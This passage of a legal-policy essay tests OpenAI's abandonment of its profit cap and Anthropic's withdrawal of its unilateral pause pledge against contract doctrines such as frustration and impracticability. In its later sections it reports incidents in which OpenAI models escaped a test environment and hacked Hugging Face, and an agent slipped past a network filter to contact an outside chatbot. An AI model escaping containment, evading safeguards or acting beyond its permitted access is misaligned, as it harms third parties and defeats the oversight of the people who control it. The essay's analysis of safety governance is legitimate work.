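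On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator for the parts of the case still without a final judgment, including Musk's antitrust claims, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Federal appeals courts usually wait until the trial judge has dealt with every claim, so the Ninth Circuit may not consider the charity ruling for some time unless she certifies it as final. Even if Musk won there, he would win only the right to have the merits heard.

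## Did the need for capital make OpenAI's promises impossible, or only costlier?

No court has answered this question. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, warns against treating the ruling against Musk as judicial approval of OpenAI's commercial model. Lord Radcliffe's test serves here only as a standard of judgement, and OpenAI could fail it without having broken any law.

To tell whether the need for capital made OpenAI's promises more expensive to keep or turned them into different obligations, we need to know what OpenAI promised, what keeping each promise would involve now, whether it could have kept the promise another way, and who had accepted the risk of higher cost.

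OpenAI has used its need for capital to justify two steps. In 2019 it began taking money from investors, and in 2025 it removed the limit on what they could earn. The case for the first step is much stronger than the case for the second.

### From $1 billion to $856 billion

OpenAI's funders pledged $1 billion in 2015, and in 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. In February 2026 it told investors to expect a computing bill of about $600 billion, and in July it raised that to $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). It also projected a cash burn (spending minus income) of $278 billion. Both figures must cover several years, since Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, gives a burn of $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027.

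How many times the cost has multiplied depends on where the count starts.

| Starting figure | 2019 estimate ($10 billion) | Projected cash burn ($278 billion) | Projected computing bill ($856 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash donated ($137 million) | 73 times | about 2,000 times | about 6,200 times |
| Sum pledged in 2015 ($1 billion) | 10 times | 278 times | 856 times |
| 2019 estimate ($10 billion) | 1 | 28 times | 86 times |

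The promisors who obtained relief after very large cost increases faced much smaller multiples than OpenAI now projects. ALCOA's non-labour costs had reached 5.7 times their original level, the wet gravel in *Mineral Park* would have cost ten or twelve times as much as usual to dig, and the ordinary water charge in Staffordshire was about 15 times the contract price. OpenAI's 2019 estimate was already ten times the pledge, and its recent projections are far higher.

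But the gravel contract set a price per yard, so a court could compare the cost of digging with what the parties had agreed. OpenAI's funders pledged a sum they were willing to give, which was not a price, because nobody said it would be enough to build AGI.

OpenAI also decided how much computing to buy. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told the California attorney general, Rob Bonta, that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, had needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. But the two models differ greatly in size, and OpenAI chose both sizes. The lawyers added that the cost of developing GPT-3 ran "into the billions of dollars". That is hard to reconcile with the funding history OpenAI published in December 2024, which shows it had raised roughly $1.3 billion in total by 2020. Perhaps the lawyers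 were counting money that Microsoft spent.

Much of OpenAI's later spending pays for a larger undertaking than the one it started with. In May 2025 it wrote that it could not supply "nearly as much AI as the world wants", and that it had "no idea" things would turn out this way when it launched the lab. Its public language has moved in the same direction. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* counts twelve mentions of AGI in the 2018 Charter and two in the principles of April 2026. Unexpected demand is a change of circumstances, but it did not obstruct anything OpenAI had promised. Similarly, if the groundnut sellers at Port Sudan had chosen to ship far more nuts, they could not have blamed the canal for the added freight costs.

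Customers also pay for some of those computers. OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, according to Reuters, so its projected cash burn is a better measure than its computing bill of how much outside funding it needs.

The ratio also shouldn't be dismissed as a mere increase in expense. Union Carbide and ALCOA were large companies that could absorb a loss on one contract, but OpenAI was a charity that had received $137 million in cash, with no other business to absorb a tenfold increase and no customers whose prices it could raise. We also can't tell from the ratio whether a lab working at a hundredth of the scale would still be doing what OpenAI said it would do, because that depends on what OpenAI said.

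### The mission itself

OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is the easiest of its promises to test, because neither OpenAI nor its main critics think it has become impossible. OpenAI says the mission "continues to guide everything we do".

In its Charter, OpenAI said it would "also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to build safe and beneficial AGI. Not for Private Gain (2025), the coalition that wrote to the attorneys general, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If someone else's AGI would satisfy OpenAI's promise, it is hard to see how the cost of building AGI could make that promise impossible to keep.

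OpenAI therefore needs no release from its purpose, and it could not use the price of computers to excuse neglecting that purpose. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the company over an attack in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he blamed an internal culture "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A year earlier, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he had said that OpenAI's concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

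Bonta's unproven claims are about public nuisance and unfair business practices and do not challenge the restructuring. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it is investing significantly more in safeguards. If Bonta proves his case, OpenAI will have fallen short of the promise it says it never changed.

### Working without investors

In 2015 OpenAI said that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Two years later Altman said in an interview, quoted in Not for Private Gain, "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." To keep that promise now, OpenAI would have to rely on gifts, grants and its own earnings. Instead, in June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a stock-market listing, though it had made no final decision on timing (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market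 debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

The best argument for releasing OpenAI from its promises is that it could not pursue its purpose without developing advanced AI itself. In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. Its founders first thought they could get there cheaply. OpenAI says it believed then that progress depended on "key ideas produced by top researchers" and less on supercomputers. That turned out to be wrong. Not for Private Gain quotes another remark, from 2022, in which Altman said that OpenAI had not foreseen how much scale would matter.

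Donations could not pay for that scale. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI "had tried and failed enough to raise the money as a nonprofit", and its lawyers told Bonta that OpenAI would have needed far more than charity could ever provide. They said that if OpenAI had lacked capital for computers and staff, companies with no commitment to beneficial AI would have overtaken it.

On this view, OpenAI in 2019 was in Henry's position in *Krell v. Henry*. Henry could have used the flat on Pall Mall, but there was no procession to watch from it. OpenAI could have gone on publishing papers with about a hundred people and a few tens of millions of dollars a year, but the people building AGI would have had no reason to listen to it. If influence over AGI was the foundation of the enterprise, carrying on without it would have been a different undertaking.

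That is a serious argument, and some of OpenAI's critics accept its first step. The open letter's signatories include the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Lucian Bebchuk, the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for work on contracts, and ten former OpenAI employees. They wrote that no one is better placed to ensure that AGI is safe than "the organization building it". They objected to the plan of December 2024 but treated the capped-profit company of 2019 as a reasonable compromise.

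The first argument against releasing OpenAI from its promises is that it never promised to lead. Its founding announcement stated only an ambition, saying OpenAI was "hoping to grow" into a leading research institution. The Charter's passage about the cutting edge is stronger, but it appears in a list of principles for carrying out the mission, and the Charter also says that helping someone else succeed would count as fulfilling that mission. Because the Charter supports both readings, it cannot prove that frontier research was the only meaningful way for OpenAI to keep its promises.

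The Charter is more damaging to OpenAI's case on who bore the risk of higher costs, because OpenAI forecast its need for substantial resources and promised to minimise conflicts of interest in the same sentence. A builder who writes that he expects a labour shortage but still promises to finish on time cannot later use the shortage as an excuse.

Still, OpenAI promised only to minimise conflicts, which is less than promising to do without investors. It could take capital, limit what investors earned and give the nonprofit control without clearly breaking that promise. In 2019 it broke the older promise, which its founders had made when they knew much less about cost. As a matter of judgement, the change in circumstances was close to the line between making that promise costlier and making it a different obligation. OpenAI kept as much of the old promise as it thought it could and, unlike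 the builder in *Davis Contractors*, said publicly what it was changing and when.

Lifting the cap in 2025 is harder to excuse. Someone who refuses to invest because his return is capped is asking for a higher return, so the problem was the price of capital. Altman had also described the cap to the US Senate in May 2023 as something firmer than a financing arrangement, saying that returns were "capped by binding legal commitments" and that the nonprofit kept the rest "for the benefit of humanity". By then OpenAI had taken billions from Microsoft. The signatories of the open letter asked what had changed between that testimony and September 2024. OpenAI's answer was mainly that its rivals had grown. Its lawyers pointed out that Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion in 2025 and that Google had committed $75 billion.

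The lawyers also wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because OpenAI could not offer them "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". They did not name anyone or say how much investment OpenAI had lost. The claim is believable, because SoftBank did make most of its investment conditional on the change. But it fits poorly with the letter's defense of the 2019 structure, which quoted a court brief in which former employees had called that structure "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". A few pages later, the lawyers argued that the structure was making it harder to compete for talent.

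OpenAI was also partly responsible for the pressure it faced. According to a court filing quoted in Not for Private Gain, investors had insisted on terms that let them withhold promised money, or take it back with interest, if OpenAI did not simplify its capital structure. Agreeing to those terms made it very expensive to keep the cap. In *Lauritzen*, the rig carrier could not use the loss of one barge as an excuse when it had chosen to promise the other to someone else. A lab that accepts money on condition that it drops a promise is in a similar position when it says it had no choice.

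### Other ways to pay

A claim of frustration normally fails if the promisor could have performed in another reasonable way. OpenAI had at least four possible alternatives, some more realistic than others.

OpenAI could have done narrower research. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, still trains and publishes language models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia committed $152 million to that work, a little more than all the cash OpenAI ever received in donations. A nonprofit lab of this size can survive and do useful science, but its models do not compete with the strongest commercial ones, and it has little influence over how other companies deploy theirs. This alternative was workable only if OpenAI's purpose did not require it to be at the frontier, which is disputed.

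Public money is harder to assess. Altman's original idea was a "Manhattan Project for AI", and governments have paid for scientific projects on that scale before. But the National Science Foundation's entire 2019 budget was about $8 billion, less than OpenAI's estimate of the cost of AGI alone, and a government that paid for the project would probably have wanted to control it. In their letter to Bonta explaining the 2019 decision, OpenAI's lawyers discussed donations and investors but not government funding. Under the American rule on inability to pay, the promisor has to show that nobody in its place could have found the money. The letter does not show that for public funds, though it is easy to believe that no such offer was available in 2019.

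A third possibility was to help someone else. In 2019 there was hardly anyone to help. OpenAI's founders had started the lab partly because they did not want Google to build AGI first, and Anthropic, which several former OpenAI staff founded, did not exist until 2021. By 2025 there were more candidates. The signatories of the open letter suggested that OpenAI could offer its computers, staff and technology to another American company or to the US government. Their suggestion is a good answer to the argument they were addressing, that America must build AGI before China does.

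As a general alternative, it fits poorly with the rest of their case. They also wrote that the main difference between OpenAI and its competitors was its legal duty to put humanity first. If so, handing its technology to a company without that duty would give up what they wanted to protect. They did say in a note that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly, so the positions don't contradict each other, but only a very good partner would have made the exchange worthwhile. The Charter doesn't make finding one easier, since OpenAI decides which projects count as "value-aligned". Its lawyers described the rivals of 2018 as having "no commitment to developing safe and socially beneficial AI", and a lab that sees its competitors this way won't find one to assist.

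Finally, OpenAI could have kept its capped-profit company. This was the most realistic alternative in 2025, because the structure had worked for six years. OpenAI had raised billions, built ChatGPT and reached more than 500 million users under it. Investors valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024 with the cap still in place, although some of them invested expecting the cap to be removed.

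If OpenAI had kept the cap, it would probably have raised less money or accepted worse terms, and it might have fallen behind Google. It would still have been a very large company doing the same kind of work. In announcing the new structure, Taylor wrote that it "gives us the ability to keep pushing the frontier of AI". Falling some way behind the frontier would have been a real loss, but only a difference of degree.

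### The nonprofit's control

Disputes about necessity rarely allow a test of whether the promisor really had no choice, but the one over OpenAI's promise about its legal form does. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control, arguing that investors needed a simpler structure. It dropped that part of the plan five months later and still completed the restructuring on which SoftBank had insisted.

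Nonprofit control had therefore not become impossible, and it is not clear that keeping it cost much. The open letter's signatories had argued this before OpenAI changed its mind. They pointed out that OpenAI complained to investors and courts mainly about the unfamiliar profit caps, and never explained why simplifying the caps required ending nonprofit control. OpenAI had said that its board could not "directly consider the interests" of those who financed it. The signatories replied that the board could consider those interests whenever doing so served the mission, and was forbidden only to favour investors at the mission's expense.

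The episode should make outsiders cautious about the capital argument generally. OpenAI presented two changes together as requirements of its investors, but one proved unnecessary once someone with legal power objected. Nobody made a comparable stand over the profit cap, so there is no similar evidence of whether investors would have accepted a higher cap or one that applied only to some of them.

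The nonprofit has less control than it had before. According to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit used to manage the commercial company, but now it appoints the directors and has the final say on safety and security. The other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The nonprofit has lost that right, except for its powers over safety and the choice of directors.

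Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, worried in December 2024 about a rich nonprofit beside a business that was free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). The final terms partly address that worry, but whether they work depends on who sits on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second independent director that the attorneys general had required. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published a year after the agreement by authors who clearly disapprove of OpenAI, counts two directors out of eleven who do not also sit on the company's board, a figure nobody disputes. It concludes that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

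OpenAI promised that a nonprofit would be in charge. It could still keep that promise at a tolerable cost, and it partly did. A higher cost of capital might explain why OpenAI wanted to weaken the nonprofit's role, but under the test it does not change the obligation.

### Publishing the research

OpenAI never claimed that a lack of money had ended its promise of openness. Publishing a paper or releasing a model costs very little once the research is done. Openness could still make it harder to raise capital, because investors may pay less for a company that gives its work away, and rivals may copy that work.

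That link is too weak to make openness impossible. In its December 2024 post, OpenAI listed open-source language models among its competition, so other developers were finding ways to pay for models they gave away. In August 2025, during its restructuring, OpenAI released two models whose weights anyone could download. Its argument for secrecy has to rest on safety, and the cost of computing is irrelevant to that argument.

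### Release from one clause

Even if OpenAI had met every part of the test for frustration, the doctrine would not have given it what it wanted, because a frustrated contract ends for both sides. If the 2015 bargain had ended that way, OpenAI's leaders would have been released from their duty to work without investors, but they would also have lost their claim to keep using what the donors had paid for.

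Some of OpenAI's opponents asked for something close to that. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. They argued that OpenAI had failed to look after the assets, not that circumstances had changed. But according to OpenAI's lawyers, they wanted the assets valued and distributed to charities "fully independent of OpenAI". The lawyers called this unjustified, saying that the nonprofit still held its main asset, its stake in the company, and had received fair value for everything it transferred in 2019.

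OpenAI wanted to keep its mission, its technology and its staff, and to drop a constraint that had become expensive. Judge Wright refused that kind of relief to the owner of the *Christos*, who wanted to keep the profitable part of his contract and charge someone else for the detour. Judge Teitelbaum did rewrite the price for ALCOA, but almost no other judge has followed him.

When OpenAI dropped the profit cap, the nonprofit received 26% of the new corporation in exchange for its right to profits above the cap and a direct stake that Not for Private Gain, citing reporting from 2023, puts at about 2%. The attorneys general extracted 20 concessions before they agreed not to object. The outcome looks more like the settlements that end most disputes over changed circumstances than like a release by a court. A promisor who renegotiates needs the other side's consent but does not have to prove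 that performance was impossible.

It is not clear who the other party to OpenAI's promise was. Under charity law, Bonta and Jennings could speak for the public, but not for a donor who had given money because OpenAI said it would never work for shareholders. Their agreement also does not show that OpenAI needed the change, since they negotiated conditions and neither announced a finding that the cap had become unworkable.

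OpenAI could reply that the comparison is unnecessary because it never asked to be released from its promise. On its account, the promise was the mission, and the structure was a means, which anyone may change. The shipowners in the Suez cases took the opposite position, arguing that a longer route was a different voyage. The judges told them that the destination was what mattered, and OpenAI likewise says that only its mission ever mattered.

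OpenAI cannot easily combine this reply with the capital argument. If the structure was only a means, OpenAI could change it for any sensible reason and had no need to show that circumstances forced the change. If it did need to show that, then it was obliged to keep the structure. OpenAI has emphasized necessity in its posts and in the letter to Bonta, which suggests that it knew people had relied on the structure.

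In American charity law, the doctrine of deviation fits this situation better than frustration does. Under it, a court can let the trustees of a charitable trust depart from the founder's instructions about how to run it if circumstances the founder did not anticipate would make those instructions defeat or seriously impair the trust's purpose. Deviation allows what OpenAI wanted, to keep the purpose and change the method, and it requires less than a radical change in circumstances. But trustees normally have to go to court first, and they cannot use it to alter the purpose. It is still undecided whether OpenAI's assets were ever subject to such a trust.

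By that standard, the 2019 decision looks defensible. Donations would not have paid for frontier research, and doing without investors would have seriously impaired OpenAI's chosen way of pursuing its purpose. Whether the 2025 decision is defensible depends on what the profit cap was for. If it was only a method of raising money, OpenAI could replace it with a better one.

Altman described the cap differently when it was new. In a conversation published in May 2019, he said a successful OpenAI might capture an almost unlimited share of all future wealth, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". The nonprofit's articles of incorporation also exclude "the private gain of any person". On that evidence, limiting what investors could take was part of what OpenAI meant by benefiting everyone. OpenAI gave up that limit to obtain cheaper capital, so its position is like that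 of Davis Contractors, which found its 78 houses more expensive to build than expected.

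## Is a safety pledge discharged when rivals will not match it?

OpenAI's argument was mainly about money. A lab can also argue that it could afford to keep a promise but keeping it would no longer do any good. Anthropic made a version of this argument in February 2026, when it gave up a promise to stop training new models if its safety measures fell behind. It said that if one lab paused while the others carried on, the world could end up less safe.

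In contract law, rivals' refusal to match a safety pledge is closer to frustration of purpose, as in *Krell v. Henry*, than to impracticability. Anthropic's pledge was not a contract with the public, so the doctrine is again only a standard for judging it.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) made the promise on 19 September, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set security and misuse protections for each level. If its models became more capable faster than it could build the protections, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". If a model passed a level during training, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

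Anthropic knew that keeping its pledge could be expensive. It promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", and planned to keep its existing models available to business partners during a pause. It measured the danger of its models against a world without other companies' advanced AI, because counting those systems would encourage a "race to the bottom". It wrote that a rival's model posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

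Anthropic foresaw one reason to relax its restrictions. It might do so if a rogue state or similar actor were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would first consult governments, and make its case in public as far as possible.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic said that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

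Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, still included the promise to pause if a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security, until that security was ready. But a footnote now treated rivals differently. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had written in 2023 about other companies' models.

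### What replaced it

Since version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review some of those reports.

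Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two cases, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. First, if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safety measures, it will match those measures, and delay until it can.

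Neither case covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when a lab is under the most pressure to hurry. The 2023 promise applied to such a race.

Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that the total danger depends on many developers, so if one of them stopped to improve its safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

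In a post published with the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And the protections for the most capable models "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". For example, a report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

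The point about impossible protections does not help Anthropic much. In 2023 it promised to pause if it could not build them, so impossibility would trigger the pause. The Chicago developer had a similar problem with its missing construction loan. Anthropic therefore needed to show that something was wrong with the pause itself.

### The cost of losing ground

The competition argument contains two claims, which Kaplan did not distinguish in his remarks to TIME. One is that Anthropic would lose its market position if it paused. The other is that a pause by Anthropic alone would no longer make anyone safer.

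The market claim is about a rise in cost, and it fails for the same reasons as the builder's claim in *Davis Contractors*. In 2023 Anthropic expected its strictest commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints", and it promised to arrange its finances so that it could stop. A promisor who sets money aside for an event has accepted the risk of it. A pause is expensive mostly because rivals move ahead, and Anthropic cannot easily call that a surprise, since it had told the British government that it was acting alone.

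To its credit, Anthropic did not rest version 3.0 on lost sales, but one step of its argument depends on them. A lab that pauses keeps its researchers and existing models, and under the 2023 plan its partners would have kept their access. It loses the ability to do useful safety research only if the pause lasts long enough for its revenue, staff or models to fall badly behind. A pause of a few weeks would hardly do that, though a pause of two years might. The Court of Appeal treated the probable length of the delay as important in *The Sea Angel*, but Anthropic did not estimate how long a pause would last in its published reasons for the change.

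Anthropic has had to move up a safety level once. It introduced the stronger protections in May 2025 without waiting for anyone else and, by its own account, "at reasonable costs".

### Has a lone pause lost its point?

The claim about danger is the better one. If it is right, a pause would hurt Anthropic without helping the people it wanted to protect. Under *Krell*, though, a promise is discharged only if both sides shared its purpose and that purpose has failed completely.

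The pledge's purpose is not obvious, but the 2023 text supports a narrow one, that Anthropic should not itself cause a catastrophe. Version 3.0 describes the old policy similarly, as a commitment to make the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever others did. A careless rival cannot defeat that purpose. Anthropic now argues that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", which is a different standard from the one it set itself.

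A defender can answer that people who welcomed the pledge wanted to be safe, and that nobody outside the company cares whose model causes a disaster. I think this is right about what the public wanted, so reducing the total danger, and not only the danger from Anthropic's models, has a good claim to be the shared purpose.

Even so, the purpose has failed only in part, because a lone pause still reduces some dangers. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use the least protected model that can give it, so Anthropic's restraint achieves little once a rival offers the same help. But a lone pause can prevent dangers that start inside the lab, because a model that was never trained cannot be stolen or sabotage the lab's work. OpenAI could have prevented its models' attack on Hugging Face by not running the test they escaped from, whatever other labs were doing.

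Anthropic's review also describes a partial failure. Anthropic had hoped the policy would force it to take safeguards seriously, and it says this worked. It had hoped rivals would copy the idea, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It had also hoped the danger thresholds would create agreement about the risks and governments would step in, but this mostly did not happen. Hutton was in a comparable position because he could still have taken passengers round the fleet, and he stayed bound.

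Timing is also a problem, because frustration requires an event. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps that sentence. The groundnut sellers could not have cancelled in October 1956 just because they expected the canal to close in November. Anthropic can fairly reply that it is better to change a pledge openly in advance than to abandon it in a crisis, and that it announced the change on a definite date, which the builder in *Davis Contractors* never did. That is a good reason to amend a promise early, but it does not show that the promise had already lost its point.

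Anthropic also helps to create the conditions it complains about. English judges will not release a promisor because of an event within his control. Anthropic does not control OpenAI or Google, but it is one of the few companies that set the pace of AI development, and every lab is a rival to the others. If each lab may drop its pledge because the others might drop theirs, no pledge will last. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

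### Was the right to change it already there?

A promisor who has reserved the right to change his promise does not need a doctrine to release him from it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made this point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the day the policy changed. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was tying itself to the mast.

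He is right about the power to revise, since Anthropic's board could change the policy from the beginning after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. The 2025 footnote also supports what he says about rivals, but the 2023 policy gives him less support. Its only exception that mentioned another developer's conduct concerned a reckless actor and an imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic had refused to use other companies' models as an excuse. Anthropic also said then that it expected most changes to be "incremental".

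A general power to amend, read as widely as possible, would leave almost nothing of the promise. Lord Justice Bingham read Wijsmuller's one-sided force majeure clause narrowly for that kind of reason. The International Law Commission's test for withdrawing a public declaration considers its terms, other people's reliance on it and any change in circumstances. The pledge's terms favour Anthropic, which reserved a right to change them. Reliance counts against Anthropic, because it had presented the pause to a government as the policy's most notable feature. Circumstances have changed, but only in part.

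OpenAI wrote a more limited exception into its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent policy, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The exception resembles a force majeure clause because it specifies the triggering event and limits how the promisor may respond.

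| Policy | What has to be true of rivals | What the lab may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions after consulting governments |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements but stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A developer has passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | Lower its safeguards, admit the overall risk and press for regulation |
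| Anthropic, February 2026 | A competitor is close, and at least one lacks strong safety measures | Continue without a duty to delay |

OpenAI's clause has weaknesses. It is easy to stay more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards, and OpenAI judges for itself whether the conditions are met. The clause may not last either, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's ordinary requirements apply until it can confirm that a rival has released such a system.

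Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires a delay only if the company has clear evidence that it leads, or strong evidence that all its serious competitors are careful. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to know. When the evidence is unclear, it may carry on, whereas under the 2023 policy it had to stop unless its own safeguards were ready. This change matters more than the wording about pauses, because labs keep most of the relevant facts about their models secret from one another.

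The best defence of the change is that it is more honest. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be open about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it will not follow. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but chose not to. A conditional promise may also influence rivals more than an unconditional one, because it gives them something in return for improving. If they all adopt strong protections, Anthropic has to match them.

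The critics reply that an unconditional promise was most valuable when rivals behaved badly, and that Anthropic has withdrawn it for that situation. Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider lab pledges not "worth the paper that they were never printed on". "Broke" is too strong if we accept that the board could amend the policy. But the honesty defence assumes that Anthropic would not have kept the promise, and predicting that you will break a promise does not usually release you from it.

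### The pauses of 2026

Before the summer of 2026, people were arguing about whether an AI company could slow down alone, but hardly any had tried. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Within six months, Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped some of their work.

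After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. The pause, announced on 18 August, covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September paper *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

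OpenAI stopped more work in September, saying it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

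These pauses count against the claim that a lab cannot stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI's condition for resuming in September is also close to Anthropic's 2023 promise to wait until the safeguards are ready. Competitors could not defeat the purpose of the pauses, because each company was trying to fix problems in its own systems.

The August pauses are weak evidence about a long pause, however. They lasted weeks, and OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after the hold on its largest run ended. Lord Reid accepted that a long enough delay could turn one undertaking into another, so a lab's losses from stopping for a fortnight are a poor guide to its losses from stopping for a year. Two leading rivals also paused some work at about the same time, so neither had to stop while the other continued at full speed. And because the pauses followed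 embarrassing accidents, they do not show what a lab would do if a safety test gave a warning before anything had gone wrong.

Each company chose when to stop, what to include and when to start again. Anthropic had already explained in April, in its public log of changes to the policy, that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate (Anthropic 2026). It now says that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it. But no one had doubted that Anthropic was allowed to pause. Under the 2023 policy, outsiders could look at its safeguards and ask whether it was obliged to pause, but in a close race with a careless rival they can now ask only whether Anthropic thinks it should.
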